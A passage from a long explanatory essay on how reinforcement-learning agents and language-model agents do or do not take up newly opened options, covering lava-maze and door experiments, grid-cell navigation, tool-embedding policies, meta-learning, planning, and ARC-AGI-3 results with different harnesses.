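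WorldCloner's result is informative because the agent's learning was switched off when the lava changed. WorldCloner freezes both the policy and the rules once training has settled, and switches learning back on when the agent's observations contradict the rules, for instance when the same rule fails twice in a row. The agent then updates its rules and does 40% of its practice in simulation and the rest in the real maze. Although one observation can correct a rule, none of this learning began until the agent happened to step on the lava.

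The study also reports that PPO needed 139,000 steps to adapt to the safe lava and WorldCloner 83,000. These figures are weak evidence of when either agent found the shortcut. They are meant to mark when an agent reached 95% of its final score, but for a final score of 0.991 that threshold is 0.941, which is lower than the 0.972 the old route already scored. The final scores are better evidence that the agents found the shortcut, because an agent cannot average 0.991 without crossing the lava.

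### Why DreamerV2 never crossed

DreamerV2 trains its world model on the agent's stored experience in the maze, and trains its policy entirely on runs that the world model simulates. Balloch and colleagues attribute the failure to this arrangement. In training, the world model had learned that lava ends the run, so simulated routes across the lava scored badly and the policy avoided it. The agent's real runs then included no steps on lava, so the world model received no data that contradicted its prediction.

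A score of 0.965 implies about 22 steps a run, so 2.5 million steps is more than 100,000 runs through the maze. The researchers repeated the test and got the same result each time. Sutton and Barto's planning agent failed in much the same way. It never took a newly opened path because its model still had a barrier there.

An agent that acts while it learns will try actions it overrates and correct its estimates, as Fujimoto and colleagues noted, but it has no reason to try actions it underrates. Continued learning therefore corrects overestimates much more reliably than underestimates, and the agent's estimate of a newly opened shortcut is too low.

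DreamerV2 adapted faster than PPO to two other changes. After the change of key, it recovered in about 530,000 steps, while PPO needed 2.25 million. After the lava became deadly, it needed 1.05 million steps, about half as many as PPO. Both changes affected the route the agent was already taking, so its ordinary runs immediately showed that its world model was wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it separately. A simple test would be to steer DreamerV2 across the lava a few times and see whether it then changed its route. DreamerV2 also samples its actions from probabilities, as PPO does, so it is unclear why its behavior varied so much less than PPO's. Three runs per agent in one maze are too few to show that agents with world models generally miss shortcuts. One agent without language, whose network developed a code for position resembling the brain's grid cells,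 does take newly opened shortcuts.

Avoiding the lava was also sensible up to a point. Suppose an agent maximises its score and believes with probability p that the lava has become safe. If it crosses and is wrong, the run ends with a score of 0. On a single run, crossing is better only when 0.991p > 0.972, so the agent would have to be more than 98% sure. If it can remember the result and has 100 runs ahead, it needs to be only about 34% sure, because it risks one run and may gain 0.019 on all of them. With 10,000 runs ahead, the threshold is about 0.5%.

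The threshold for trying the locked door on a single run was only 1 in 9, so the lava maze is a much harsher test. An agent could reasonably refuse to step on lava for a day, but never checking in 100,000 runs is hard to defend. None of the three agents made a calculation like this. Their training only adjusted probabilities and predictions in response to what they experienced.

Entering the lava is also an old action with a new effect. An option never tried in training would have no such history of bad results, so an agent might come across it sooner.

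### Do agents that explore more find the shortcut?

If agents struggle because they stop trying things, a method that makes them try more should help. Balloch (2024) tested this in his doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*. He ran PPO on its own and with each of ten exploration methods through five changes, including one that made lava safe. All the agents kept learning after the change.

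More exploration did not reliably help. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") did best on the shortcut. It gives the network an extra random input and rewards the agent for behaving differently depending on that input, so the agent keeps a range of behaviours. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights, failed to find the shortcut. Three methods that give the agent an extra reward for exploring did not find it consistently: Never Give Up (NGU), the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) and Generative Intrinsic Reward Learning (GIRL).

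NoisyNets had been one of the best methods in other tests. When the key changed, it recovered fastest, in about 965,000 steps compared with 1.5 million for PPO alone. So recovering quickly from a route that stopped working did not make an agent good at finding a better one. Balloch suggests this is because a shortcut causes no drop in performance that would push the agent to explore.

He also offers an explanation for ICM's generally weak results. ICM rewards the agent for reaching situations it predicted badly, but it counts only changes that the agent's own actions cause, so it may steer the agent away from other changes in the environment. This explanation does not fit the lava very well. Surviving a step onto lava results from the agent's own action, and the agent would have predicted it badly, so ICM should give that step a large reward. A more likely problem is that the agent receives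 the reward only after taking the step.

Balloch concludes that encouraging diverse behaviour matters more for shortcuts than for other changes. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from one shortcut in one maze, and NGU, which he also classes as a diversity method, did not find the shortcut consistently. The results support the narrower claim that DIAYN's particular combination of randomness and varied behaviour worked where the randomness of NoisyNets did not.

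### A measure that misses the shortcut

The dissertation's main measure of speed, adaptive efficiency, gives a different ranking. It is the number of steps an agent needs after the change to reach 95% of the best performance in the new maze, so lower is better. On the safe lava, ICM and GIRL tie for first at 20,500 steps. DIAYN is ninth of eleven, averaging 58,000.

The threshold is again the problem, because an agent could pass without touching the lava if the scores are like those in the WorldCloner study. It would score 0.972 on the old route and need only 0.941. Six of the eleven agents also have exactly the same figure, 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs, which suggests that they passed as soon as the measure could register a pass.

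Balloch's other summary measure averages an agent's final score before the change with its mean score afterwards. An agent that stayed on the old route would get 0.972, and one that switched to the lava shortcut at once would get about 0.982. For eight of the eleven agents, the variation between runs is larger than the gap between those two values. DIAYN has the highest value, 0.970, but PPO on its own gets 0.966. NoisyNets gets a much lower 0.769, which suggests that in some runs it lost the old route as well, even though that route still worked.

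The reward curves are therefore better evidence of whether an agent has found the shortcut. If it has, its score rises above the old level and stays there; otherwise the score stays flat. Balloch's account of which methods succeeded is based on these curves. The share of runs in which the agent crosses the lava would be an even more direct measure, since it would not depend on how much the shortcut increases the reward.

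The dissertation also addresses the weakness that DreamerV2 had shown. A world model learns mostly from the places its policy visits, which Balloch compares to a commuter whose mental map has shrunk to a single route to work. He developed a way of choosing training data to reduce this problem and tested it on DreamerV3, the next version of the system. The changes in his tests were a new key, walls replaced by deadly lava, and simulated bodies with different thighs or torsos. None of these was a shortcut, so the tests don't show whether DreamerV3 would take the shortcut across the lava.

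### People and frozen agents

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) included people and a fully frozen agent, both absent from the lava experiments, although it was not a shortcut test. It used a research version of Angry Birds, in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. After some normal levels, the game changed in one of eight ways, and each change appeared in five kinds of physical problem, such as rolling an object or making one fall. The researchers designed the altered levels so that nobody could avoid the change and the solution differed from the one in the normal levels.

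The 47 human players were not experienced at the game. The agents included three versions of DQN, a value-based method. The first was frozen and always took the action with the highest estimated value. The second kept updating its network after the change. The third used NAPPING, an add-on designed to help agents adapt to new conditions. The table gives the share of levels that each passed late in the altered sequence, averaged over the five kinds of problem.

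| Change | People | Frozen DQN | DQN, still learning | DQN with NAPPING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new colour | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| A fan blows objects to the right | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| The slingshot moves to the other side | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gravity is upside down | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

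The frozen agent coped fairly well with a new colour, which hardly affects where to aim. With the fan it passed 6% of levels, and it did no better late in the sequence than overall. People passed 73% of the fan levels overall and 85% of the last two, so they were improving as they played. Ordinary continued learning helped DQN only a little, even though failing a level was a signal that its old solution no longer worked. If a shortcut had opened instead, the old solution would still have worked, so DQN would not have had that signal.

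The comparison between people and agents is uneven in both directions. The agents saw forty altered levels in each sequence and people saw only four, which may be why DQN with NAPPING overtook people on the magnetic objects. The researchers also told the learning agents when the change had happened, whereas people had to notice it themselves, which they usually did on the first altered level. But people had lifelong experience of wind and magnets, while DQN had practised only on normal levels of the same kind. The zeros for the moved slingshot and the inverted gravity are partly due to the ready-made trajectory planner that the researchers gave the agents for aiming. The planner assumed normal conditions, and Gamage and colleagues note that adapting would have required adjusting it.

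The results for frozen agents also depend on how varied their training was. In NovPhy, each agent trained on levels from a single template. The lava maze was a small grid, where an agent could find the shortcut by taking a few unusual steps. In a larger environment, finding a shortcut by chance could take far longer, but training there could also teach an agent more about paths and obstacles and so help it recognise a new path.

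A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that puts reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents in the same changed environment. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) has a design that would suit one. It tests agents on tasks in a computer terminal after someone has altered part of the environment. The agent either has to discover the change for itself or receives a note of two to six sentences that describes the change but gives no hint of how to adapt. In the lava maze, the equivalent note would be that lava no longer ends the run. A language-model agent could read this note, but the agents that walked past the lava had no way to take it in.

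## Which agents without language do use new options without retraining?

Some agents that process no language take a better route soon after it opens, even with frozen weights. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained an agent by deep reinforcement learning, froze its weights and then opened shorter corridors to the goal. The agent used these corridors, but comparison agents with the same kind of maze training did not use them reliably.

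### A code for the goal's position

The design draws on neuroscience. A place cell in a rat's brain fires when the rat is in one particular spot, while a grid cell fires at many spots that form a regular hexagonal pattern. According to one theory, grid cells let an animal work out the distance and direction to a remembered place.

Banino and colleagues first trained a network to track its position from its speed and turning. After 15 seconds in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, its estimate was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. About a quarter of the units in one layer came to fire in hexagonal patterns, as grid cells do, although the researchers had not built any grid cells into the network.

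They then connected a network of this kind to a policy, a recurrent network that carries a set of numbers from each step to the next and so can retain information while its weights stay fixed. At every step, the policy receives the camera view, the last reward, the last action and the grid layer's activity at the agent's current position. When the agent reaches the goal, the software stores the grid layer's activity at that moment and supplies it to the policy from then on. The policy can then compare a code for the agent's position with a code for the goal's.

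A corridor of 17 squares, numbered 0 to 16, shows why this is useful. The agent stores each position as two remainders, after division by 5 and by 7, so square 4 becomes (4, 4) and a goal on square 15 becomes (0, 1). Subtracting the first pair from the second gives −4 and −3, which are equivalent to remainders of 1 and 4. The only displacement between −16 and 16 with those remainders is 11, so the goal is 11 squares ahead. The same subtraction works for any two squares, even if the agent has never walked between them.

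In the maze with the locked door, suppose the goal is three squares due east of the second square. A policy that has learned to take openings facing the goal needs no further learning to use the door once it opens. Its input already contained the goal's direction and now also shows an opening on that side, so the policy produces the new route with the same computation it used in every earlier maze.

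The researchers did not give the policy network a subtraction rule, so they tested whether it had learned something equivalent. In one test, they replaced the stored goal code with the code for a random place the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that place and circled it, although there was no goal there. In another, they trained an agent without the goal code. It scored 123 on average, close to a standard agent's 112 and well below the full agent's 289.

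The evidence that the grid-like units themselves matter is weaker. Silencing the most grid-like quarter of the goal code's units gave an average score of 126, while silencing a random quarter gave 153, a difference of only about 0.4 standard deviations. Banino and colleagues suggest that the difference is small because the network was trained with some units silenced and learned to tolerate the loss.

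### Two mazes with new corridors

One comparison agent was A3C, a standard policy-gradient agent without the position network. Another, the place-cell agent, received its exact position and the goal's position in a code modelled on place cells. Each cell responded within a radius of roughly 7.5 cm, in mazes 2.7 metres wide. Two distant places therefore share almost no active cells, so comparing their codes reveals little about the distance or direction between them.

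Agents trained in a new maze each episode, and its doors opened or closed at random every time the agent reached the goal. Each arrival earned 10 points, and an episode lasted 90 seconds. The grid-cell agent averaged 284 points, the place-cell agent 91 and A3C 49. A professional human player averaged 240.5 after ten practice episodes. In similar mazes without the changing doors, the grid-cell agent scored 347, the place-cell agent 259 and A3C 137. The grid-cell agent's score was therefore 18% lower with changing doors, and the other two agents' scores were each about 65% lower.

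The first shortcut test used a version of the sunburst maze, which the psychologist Edward Tolman devised for rats. Five parallel corridors led towards the goal, each with a door at the end nearest the start. At first, only the fifth door was open. After the agent reached the goal once, all five doors opened and the agent returned to the start. The weights stayed frozen throughout. Over 100 episodes, the grid-cell agent strongly preferred the most direct corridors and averaged 124 points, while the place-cell agent averaged 61 and A3C 60.

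The second test, the double E-maze, controls what the agents had seen more strictly. It has a central room with three corridors on each side and a goal at the bottom left or bottom right. During a billion steps of training in this maze, the corridor nearest the goal was closed at both ends, so no agent entered it or saw inside. The agents had to use whichever of the two longer corridors was open at the time. The grid-cell and place-cell agents did about equally well in training.

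For the test, the researchers froze the weights and opened every corridor once the agent had reached the goal. The grid-cell agent took the short corridor, while the place-cell agent and A3C kept to the longer routes they had learned. The score gap between the grid-cell and place-cell agents grew from 0.27 standard deviations in training to 1.89 in the test.

The form of the position code seems to explain the result. All three agents had recurrent policies, so memory alone doesn't explain it. Neither does knowing the position, because the place-cell agent received its exact location while the grid-cell agent had to estimate its own.

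However, only the particular corridor was new to the agents, since doors had opened and closed throughout training. The agent also had to reach the goal by the old route before it had a goal code to use. It may not have compared route lengths, since heading for the opening nearest the goal's direction would produce the same choices. Neither maze had a door that faced the goal but led to a dead end, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

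### Actions that come with a record

A sense of direction doesn't help with the fifth move, "jump", because the policy still has no output for it. Jain and colleagues' network avoids this problem by scoring every available action with the same function.

The main test environment was CREATE, a physics puzzle in which the agent places tools such as ramps, fans and trampolines to steer a ball to a goal. The game has 2,111 tools, and the agent trains with about half of them. To describe a tool, a script fires a test ball at it from many angles and at many speeds and records how the ball moves. An encoder network compresses the recordings into 128 numbers. It is trained with a second network that reconstructs the ball's paths from those numbers, so the numbers must capture how the tool behaves.

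The policy computes a score f(cᵢ, s) for each tool, where cᵢ is the tool's 128 numbers and s is an encoding of the current screen. The softmax formula then turns the scores of the tools available in that episode into probabilities.

A new action therefore gets its score from an already trained function, not from an untrained output. Suppose the function gives an action 2 points for every square it brings the agent closer to the goal. North scores 2, south −2, and east and west 0, so the agent goes north 78% of the time. If someone adds "jump" with a record showing that it moves the agent two squares toward the goal, it scores 4, and the agent has an 85% chance of jumping at the first opportunity.

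For a policy to use new tools without retraining, its training must keep it from relying on just a few tools. Jain and colleagues gave their policy a different random selection of tools in each episode and added a reward for varied choices. Without the random selection, the policy did better on the training tools and worse on new ones.

With these measures, the frozen policy could often use tools it had not seen in training. Its success declined gradually as the test tools became less like the training tools. It solved a fair share of puzzles even when whole classes of tools were new, such as fans and conveyor belts after training with ramps and cannons. It sometimes failed because it placed a tool slightly out of position or misjudged which way a conveyor belt ran. On one task, a conventional policy needed about 3 million steps of training on the new tools to match what the frozen policy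 achieved with no training on them.

Comparison with a simpler method shows what the shared scoring function adds. The researchers trained a conventional policy and, at test time, replaced each tool it chose with the most similar new tool. It did well in training but poorly in the test. The replacement can behave like the chosen tool in most respects but differ in the one that matters for the puzzle.

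The main drawback is the number of recordings needed. Jain and colleagues describe 1,024 ball paths per tool, though *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* (Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo, 2025) puts the number used at 45. Alchihabi and colleagues reduced it to between five and nine. Their system, AGLO, compares recordings across tools when it encodes them, and during training it also creates synthetic tools by blending the codes of two real ones. The table shows how often the ball reached the goal when all the tools were new.

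| Recordings per tool | Task | Jain and colleagues' encoder | AGLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Push | 3% | 23% |
| 5 | Navigate | 2% | 13% |
| 5 | Obstacle | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | Push | 5% | 21% |
| 9 | Navigate | 0% | 16% |
| 9 | Obstacle | 0% | 8% |

AGLO is clearly better, but it still fails on roughly four out of five attempts at the easiest task. The new tools are not the only cause of failure, because with so few recordings the older method learned poorly even on its training tools. Most of AGLO's improvement came from the synthetic tools. When Alchihabi and colleagues left them out, AGLO's success on Push with five recordings fell from 23% to 7%. This fits the earlier result that a policy performs better with new tools if its training tools vary more.

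In both systems, somebody has to test the tool in advance and give the agent the recordings, because the agent does not find out for itself what a tool does. The method therefore suits entirely new actions better than old actions whose effects have changed. For example, if the recording for "step east" was made in an empty room, it will not show that the agent can now step east through a door that has been unlocked.

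### Learning to experiment

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to gather information during use. The agent practises on many tasks, makes several attempts at each, and keeps its memory between attempts. Training adds up the reward from all the attempts, so it can reinforce an action that reduces reward at first but increases it later. Once the weights are frozen, the agent adapts by using its memory.

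Suppose the maze agent trains in thousands of mazes, with ten runs in each. The door looks the same in every maze but is unlocked in a quarter of them. An agent that never tries the door scores 80 over the ten runs. One that pushes it on the first run and remembers the result scores 160 if the door opens and 7 + 9 × 8 = 79 if it doesn't. Its average is 0.25 × 160 + 0.75 × 79 = 99.25.

A policy that receives only the current view can't do this, because it has no record of a failed push. Its best strategy is to push with a probability of about 0.39 whenever it stands there, which earns an average of 83 over ten runs. Memory therefore adds about 16 points in this training, so the reward favors policies that use it.

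Whether the agent learns to try doors depends on the mazes it trains in. If every door had been locked, even an agent with a perfect memory would have learned to walk past them. If doors never changed during the ten runs in training, the agent learns not to try a door again after one failed push, so unlocking that door before the sixth run will not change its behaviour.

DeepMind has built much larger systems on this principle. Its Algorithm Distillation (2022) uses a transformer, a network that can take a long record of past steps as input. The transformer learns to predict the next action in logs of reinforcement-learning agents improving at many tasks. Each log runs from poor play to good play, so to predict accurately, the transformer must learn how behaviour changes as results come in. It can then improve at related new tasks with its weights frozen. AdA, a DeepMind agent from 2023,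 trained by reinforcement learning on a vast range of generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, and could improve within a few attempts at tasks absent from its training.

The same approach can replace the advance recordings that Jain and colleagues needed. Alchihabi and colleagues describe a 2023 method, Headless Algorithm Distillation, in which a transformer infers what unseen actions are like from examples in its input.

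Improving at a new task is easier in one respect than finding a shortcut, because the agent has no working solution yet, so it has much to gain from trying other actions. An agent that has learned to stop experimenting once it finds an adequate solution may keep using the old route and never look for the shortcut.

### Planning at the moment of choice

An agent that does decision-time planning predicts the results of several possible actions before choosing one. It needs a world model and a way to score the predicted outcomes.

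On the maze's second square, going north is worth 9 points, and the frozen value-based agent had a stored estimate of 8 for going east. A planner recalculates the value of going east each time. If its model predicts that the door will open, the value is 17, and the planner goes through the door on its first run. If the model predicts that the door is locked, the value is 8, and the planner goes north. If the model gives only a probability that the door will open, the threshold for going east is again 1 in 9.

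Longer routes take more searching. From the second square, the new route takes three steps, and there are only 4³ = 64 sequences of three moves. The old route takes eleven more steps, which allows about 4 million sequences. Practical planners often look a few steps ahead and then use a learned estimate of the value of the position they reach. A planner that looks three steps past the second square finds the goal itself. If it looks only one step ahead, its choice depends on an estimated value for the square behind the door, which no training run visited. It then has the same problem as the agents Fujimoto and colleagues studied, whose networks gave unrealistic values to unfamiliar cases.

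Planning is only as good as the model's predictions. A programmer can supply exact rules for chess, but a model of a building or a computer network usually has to be learned. A model trained on both open and locked doors may predict correctly when given an image of an open one, but if its training included this door only when it was locked, it has no data on what lies beyond. A planner using DreamerV2's outdated model would have avoided the lava too.

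Sutton and Barto's textbook describes a partial remedy. One of their agents found the newly opened path because its planning added a bonus of κ√τ to the predicted reward for any move it had not tried for τ steps, where κ is a small constant. In the door maze, going east is 1 point worse than going north according to the outdated model. With κ = 0.01, the bonus makes up for that difference after 10,000 steps, and the agent tries the door. It must then be able to update its model with what it finds. The bonus also makes the agent occasionally retry doors that are still locked.

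### The lava maze again

These agents use new options because each has information relevant to the option when it chooses, and training has taught it to use that kind of information in many different situations. The failures of the comparison agents suggest that both conditions are necessary. The place-cell agent had accurate information about where the goal was, but in a form that did not carry over to an unexplored corridor. When trained without random selections, Jain and colleagues' policy still had good descriptions of new tools but used them less well.

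Each agent can still handle only a narrow range of changes, and probably none of them would cross lava that had become safe without looking different. The grid-cell agent's goal code would point across the lava, but the agent would have learned in training to go around lava as it goes around walls. An agent that relies on recordings would have an outdated record of what happens when it steps forward. A meta-trained agent would test the lava only if lava had sometimes been safe in its training mazes, and a planner would predict that stepping on the lava ends the run. Developers could prepare any of these agents by including safe lava in training, but they would have to anticipate that change.

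## How can a language-model agent use an option that its training never contained?

A language-model agent could learn about the safe lava from a one-sentence note in its input. To use that option, it must also be able to perform the action, form some idea of what the action will do, compare it with the current plan and take account of the result.

### Actions made of text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each new token, the network gives every entry in the vocabulary a preference, and the softmax formula turns the preferences into probabilities, as in the maze policy. An action, however, is usually a string of several tokens, so the model can write the name of a tool that did not exist during training. The probability that it writes a particular command of n tokens, given its input h, is

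P(c₁ | h) × P(c₂ | h, c₁) × … × P(cₙ | h, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁).

If a tool's name takes three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a program that draws tokens at random will write the name once in 10¹⁵ attempts on average. One line of input with the name and a description that suits the task can make all three tokens likely at once. A language model might then give them probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.99, which multiply to 0.88. The probabilities of the four unlikely steps in the maze also multiplied, but only luck or further training could help there.

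Software around the model, often called a harness, turns the model's text into an action. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) use a simple harness in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. At every step, it sends the model instructions, the required answer format, and a record of recent observations, actions and rewards. The model writes brief reasoning, followed by "ACTION=" and a label. A pattern-matching routine extracts the label, and the environment carries out the action. The harness then adds the result to the record for the next step.

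The harness also limits which options the agent has. If the model writes a label that is not on the list, Schmied and colleagues' routine takes a random action instead. A harness that runs any terminal command the model writes allows far more options, including ones its designers have not thought of.

### A tool that replaces five steps

Suppose an agent has to combine the sales files of twelve shops. For each shop, it unpacks the file, converts it to a common format, corrects the dates, deletes duplicate rows and adds the rest to a master table. That takes five commands per shop, or 60 in all. After finishing two shops, the agent lists the contents of a folder and finds a program called foldsheets, which a colleague wrote last week.

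The model's training data cannot have included this program, but they included many others. The program's name suggests that it merges spreadsheets. Many programs print instructions if the user types their name followed by "--help". The agent does this, and its input now includes a short description of the program, which cleans one shop's file and adds it to the master table.

Next, the model writes some reasoning, which also becomes part of the input, so a sentence such as "this does all five steps at once" makes the new command more probable. A careful agent might also work out whether a trial is worthwhile. The old method would take 50 commands for the ten remaining shops. Reading the instructions, running the program on one shop and checking the result takes three commands. If the program works, the other nine shops take one command each, which brings the total to 12. If it fails without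 doing damage, the total is 53. If p is the probability that the program works, trying it takes fewer commands on average when 12p + 53(1 − p) < 50, which means p above about 7%. With only one shop left, p would have to be above 60%.

The agent runs the program on the third shop and gets an error message about a missing option, "--year". It adds the year and runs the command again. The new rows appear in the master table, and the agent checks a few of them against the shop's file. It then uses foldsheets for the other nine shops. Even with the failed attempt, the ten shops take 13 commands instead of 50.

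The agent never needed a reward for using foldsheets, because it had good evidence about the program before its first trial. After the trial, the successful result in its input made the agent more likely to use the same command for the next shop. If the agent starts again next week without a record of this session, it won't remember the program but can find it again by listing the folder.

Expectations from pretraining can also mislead an agent. Almost everything people have written about lava describes it as deadly, so without the note a language-model agent would probably avoid the safe lava as firmly as DreamerV2 did. Conversely, an agent may be too ready to run a harmful program that has a helpful name. The agent's willingness to look around also comes partly from RL post-training, in which developers often train models to use tools, just as meta-reinforcement learning trains agents to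 experiment.

### Games without instructions

Foldsheets had a descriptive name, instructions and a clear error message. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests agents without any of these, using small computer games with newly invented rules. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Language models learn from the prompt that they are playing a game and should win it, and how to submit an action.

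The designers also tried to remove anything a player could recognise. The games contain no words, numbers, familiar pictures such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". Players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and other agents. Each game goes by a four-character code, and its title is secret because it might give away the goal. The actions look the same from game to game, but their effects are new each time.

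Luck helps little beyond the first level, which serves as a tutorial. The designers calculated that random play wins the first level of one public game once in 355 attempts. For later levels, they ran random players for a million steps and required that none win. Each new level also combines things the player should have learned earlier, so a player who got through by chance would soon be stuck.

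If a good human player finishes a level in h actions and the agent takes a actions, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A cap on the ratio prevents an agent that happens to find a two-action exploit from inflating its score. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Only actions that affect the game count, so reasoning doesn't lower the score.

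Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely at first sight. It sent the others back to their developers for changes. The claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that everyone did. Still, the players had no training for the task, and their successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

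At the release in March 2026, the best language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the private games that the Foundation uses for official results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. On a set of 55 five-level games, an agent that finished the first level of four games at human speed, and nothing else, would score about 0.5%. These models could already write working software and use unfamiliar programs, so they evidently relied heavily on descriptions and on knowledge of similar cases.

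Agents that did not use language had scored higher in a small preview competition the previous summer, but the games were different, so the scores are not comparable. The winner, StochasticGoose, used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the image, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. According to the Foundation, both leading entries used informed search, trying as much as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination.

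Two models released soon afterwards were no better than Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. But The Decoder reported that by the end of July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, about four times the previous record. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same kind of official conditions and 99.9% with a different harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

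### The same weights with a better memory

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is evidence about how these agents learn, because the model was the same in both cases. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats models from all companies alike. It gives the model everything it needs to solve the game, but the model must write down anything it will need later, because only these visible notes carry over from turn to turn. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and applies compaction, which condenses the older part of a long conversation.

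ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model generates before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made hardly any difference: Astra scored 96.7% with effort set to "none" and 98.6% at maximum. With the Standard harness, it scored only 62.7% at maximum effort, so more thinking on each turn did not make up for a poorer record of earlier turns. The two headline figures come from different settings, so the like-for-like comparison is between the two maximum-effort scores.

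Oddly, "none" beats "low" by a wide margin in the Standard column, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which this harness preserves. ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Its score across the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text per game, according to Noqta, a technology blog.

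Noqta's account of the official harness at that time helps explain the low scores. The model could see its past moves but not the reasoning behind them. Once the conversation passed about 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. If each grid cell takes two characters, one picture of the grid takes about 8,200, so the record would hold only about 21 pictures. By the time the agent reached a difficult level, it might have lost the early experiments that showed what the keys do.

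These comparisons are good evidence that a language-model agent's adaptation depends on its input and memory. With the weights frozen and the games unchanged, keeping more of the agent's own history nearly tripled one model's score and brought another's close to the maximum. The labels "in-context agent" and "fixed-policy agent" therefore apply to a model and its harness together, because the same model behaves much more like a fixed-policy agent when its harness discards its discoveries.

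The harness also complicates comparisons between models. Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's own harness on the public games, which the Foundation made easier. Official scores come from the private games, so Sol's result is hard to compare with Opus 5's 30.2%, although The Decoder reports it as the better score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the same complaint about the launch coverage of Astra, including some of TNW's own, which compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that companies can use different settings if everyone reports the settings and costs clearly.

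### How Astra learned the rules

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not get its score by trying everything. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

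In its notes in the Standard harness, Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned to make. In one game, it listed the coordinates of the cell that rotates a mechanism and of the cells that lengthen or shorten the mechanism's parts. Each of these entries records a newly discovered affordance in a form that the model can use on later turns.

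ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own code, using a harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened on screen. This is decision-time planning with a world model that the agent built while playing, rather than one supplied by a programmer or learned in earlier training. The agent corrected the model when a prediction failed.

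Such corrections have the same limitation as DreamerV2's world model. If Astra wrote a rule that some red area was deadly and then planned every route around that area, no observation would contradict the rule. A reasoning agent can at least notice that it has never tested the rule and decide to test it.

Some entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* explicitly require the agent to test its ideas about a game before using them. An agent called Tycho keeps a runnable model of each game and tests it for errors before planning with it. Another, Retrodict, is not allowed to act on a proposed rule until the rule reproduces everything that has happened in the game so far. Tycho's developers report a score of 100% on the public games, but this is weak evidence of learning because the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that gets 100% on the same games by replaying human moves.

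The private games are better protected, though it is hard to be sure what a model has practised. The Foundation found a sign that one model was already familiar with an older set of its puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's name. To reduce this problem, the designers made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones. OpenAI could still have trained Astra on many other puzzle games, which would have taught it useful ways to experiment. Exploring new games would then be a trained skill, but Astra would still have had to discover each private game's rules.

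The results also depend on how orderly the games are. Their rules never change, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal. ARC Prize points out that the real world is less orderly, and it does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. An agent in an office may face a program that works only on Mondays, or lose a permission halfway through a job.

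### Buttons that nobody pressed

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, found that the language models of the time did not explore reliably in multi-armed bandits, a standard problem in reinforcement learning. In this problem, the agent has a limited number of presses to use on several buttons, each of which gives a random reward with its own fixed average. It must try enough buttons to find a good one without wasting too many presses on bad ones.

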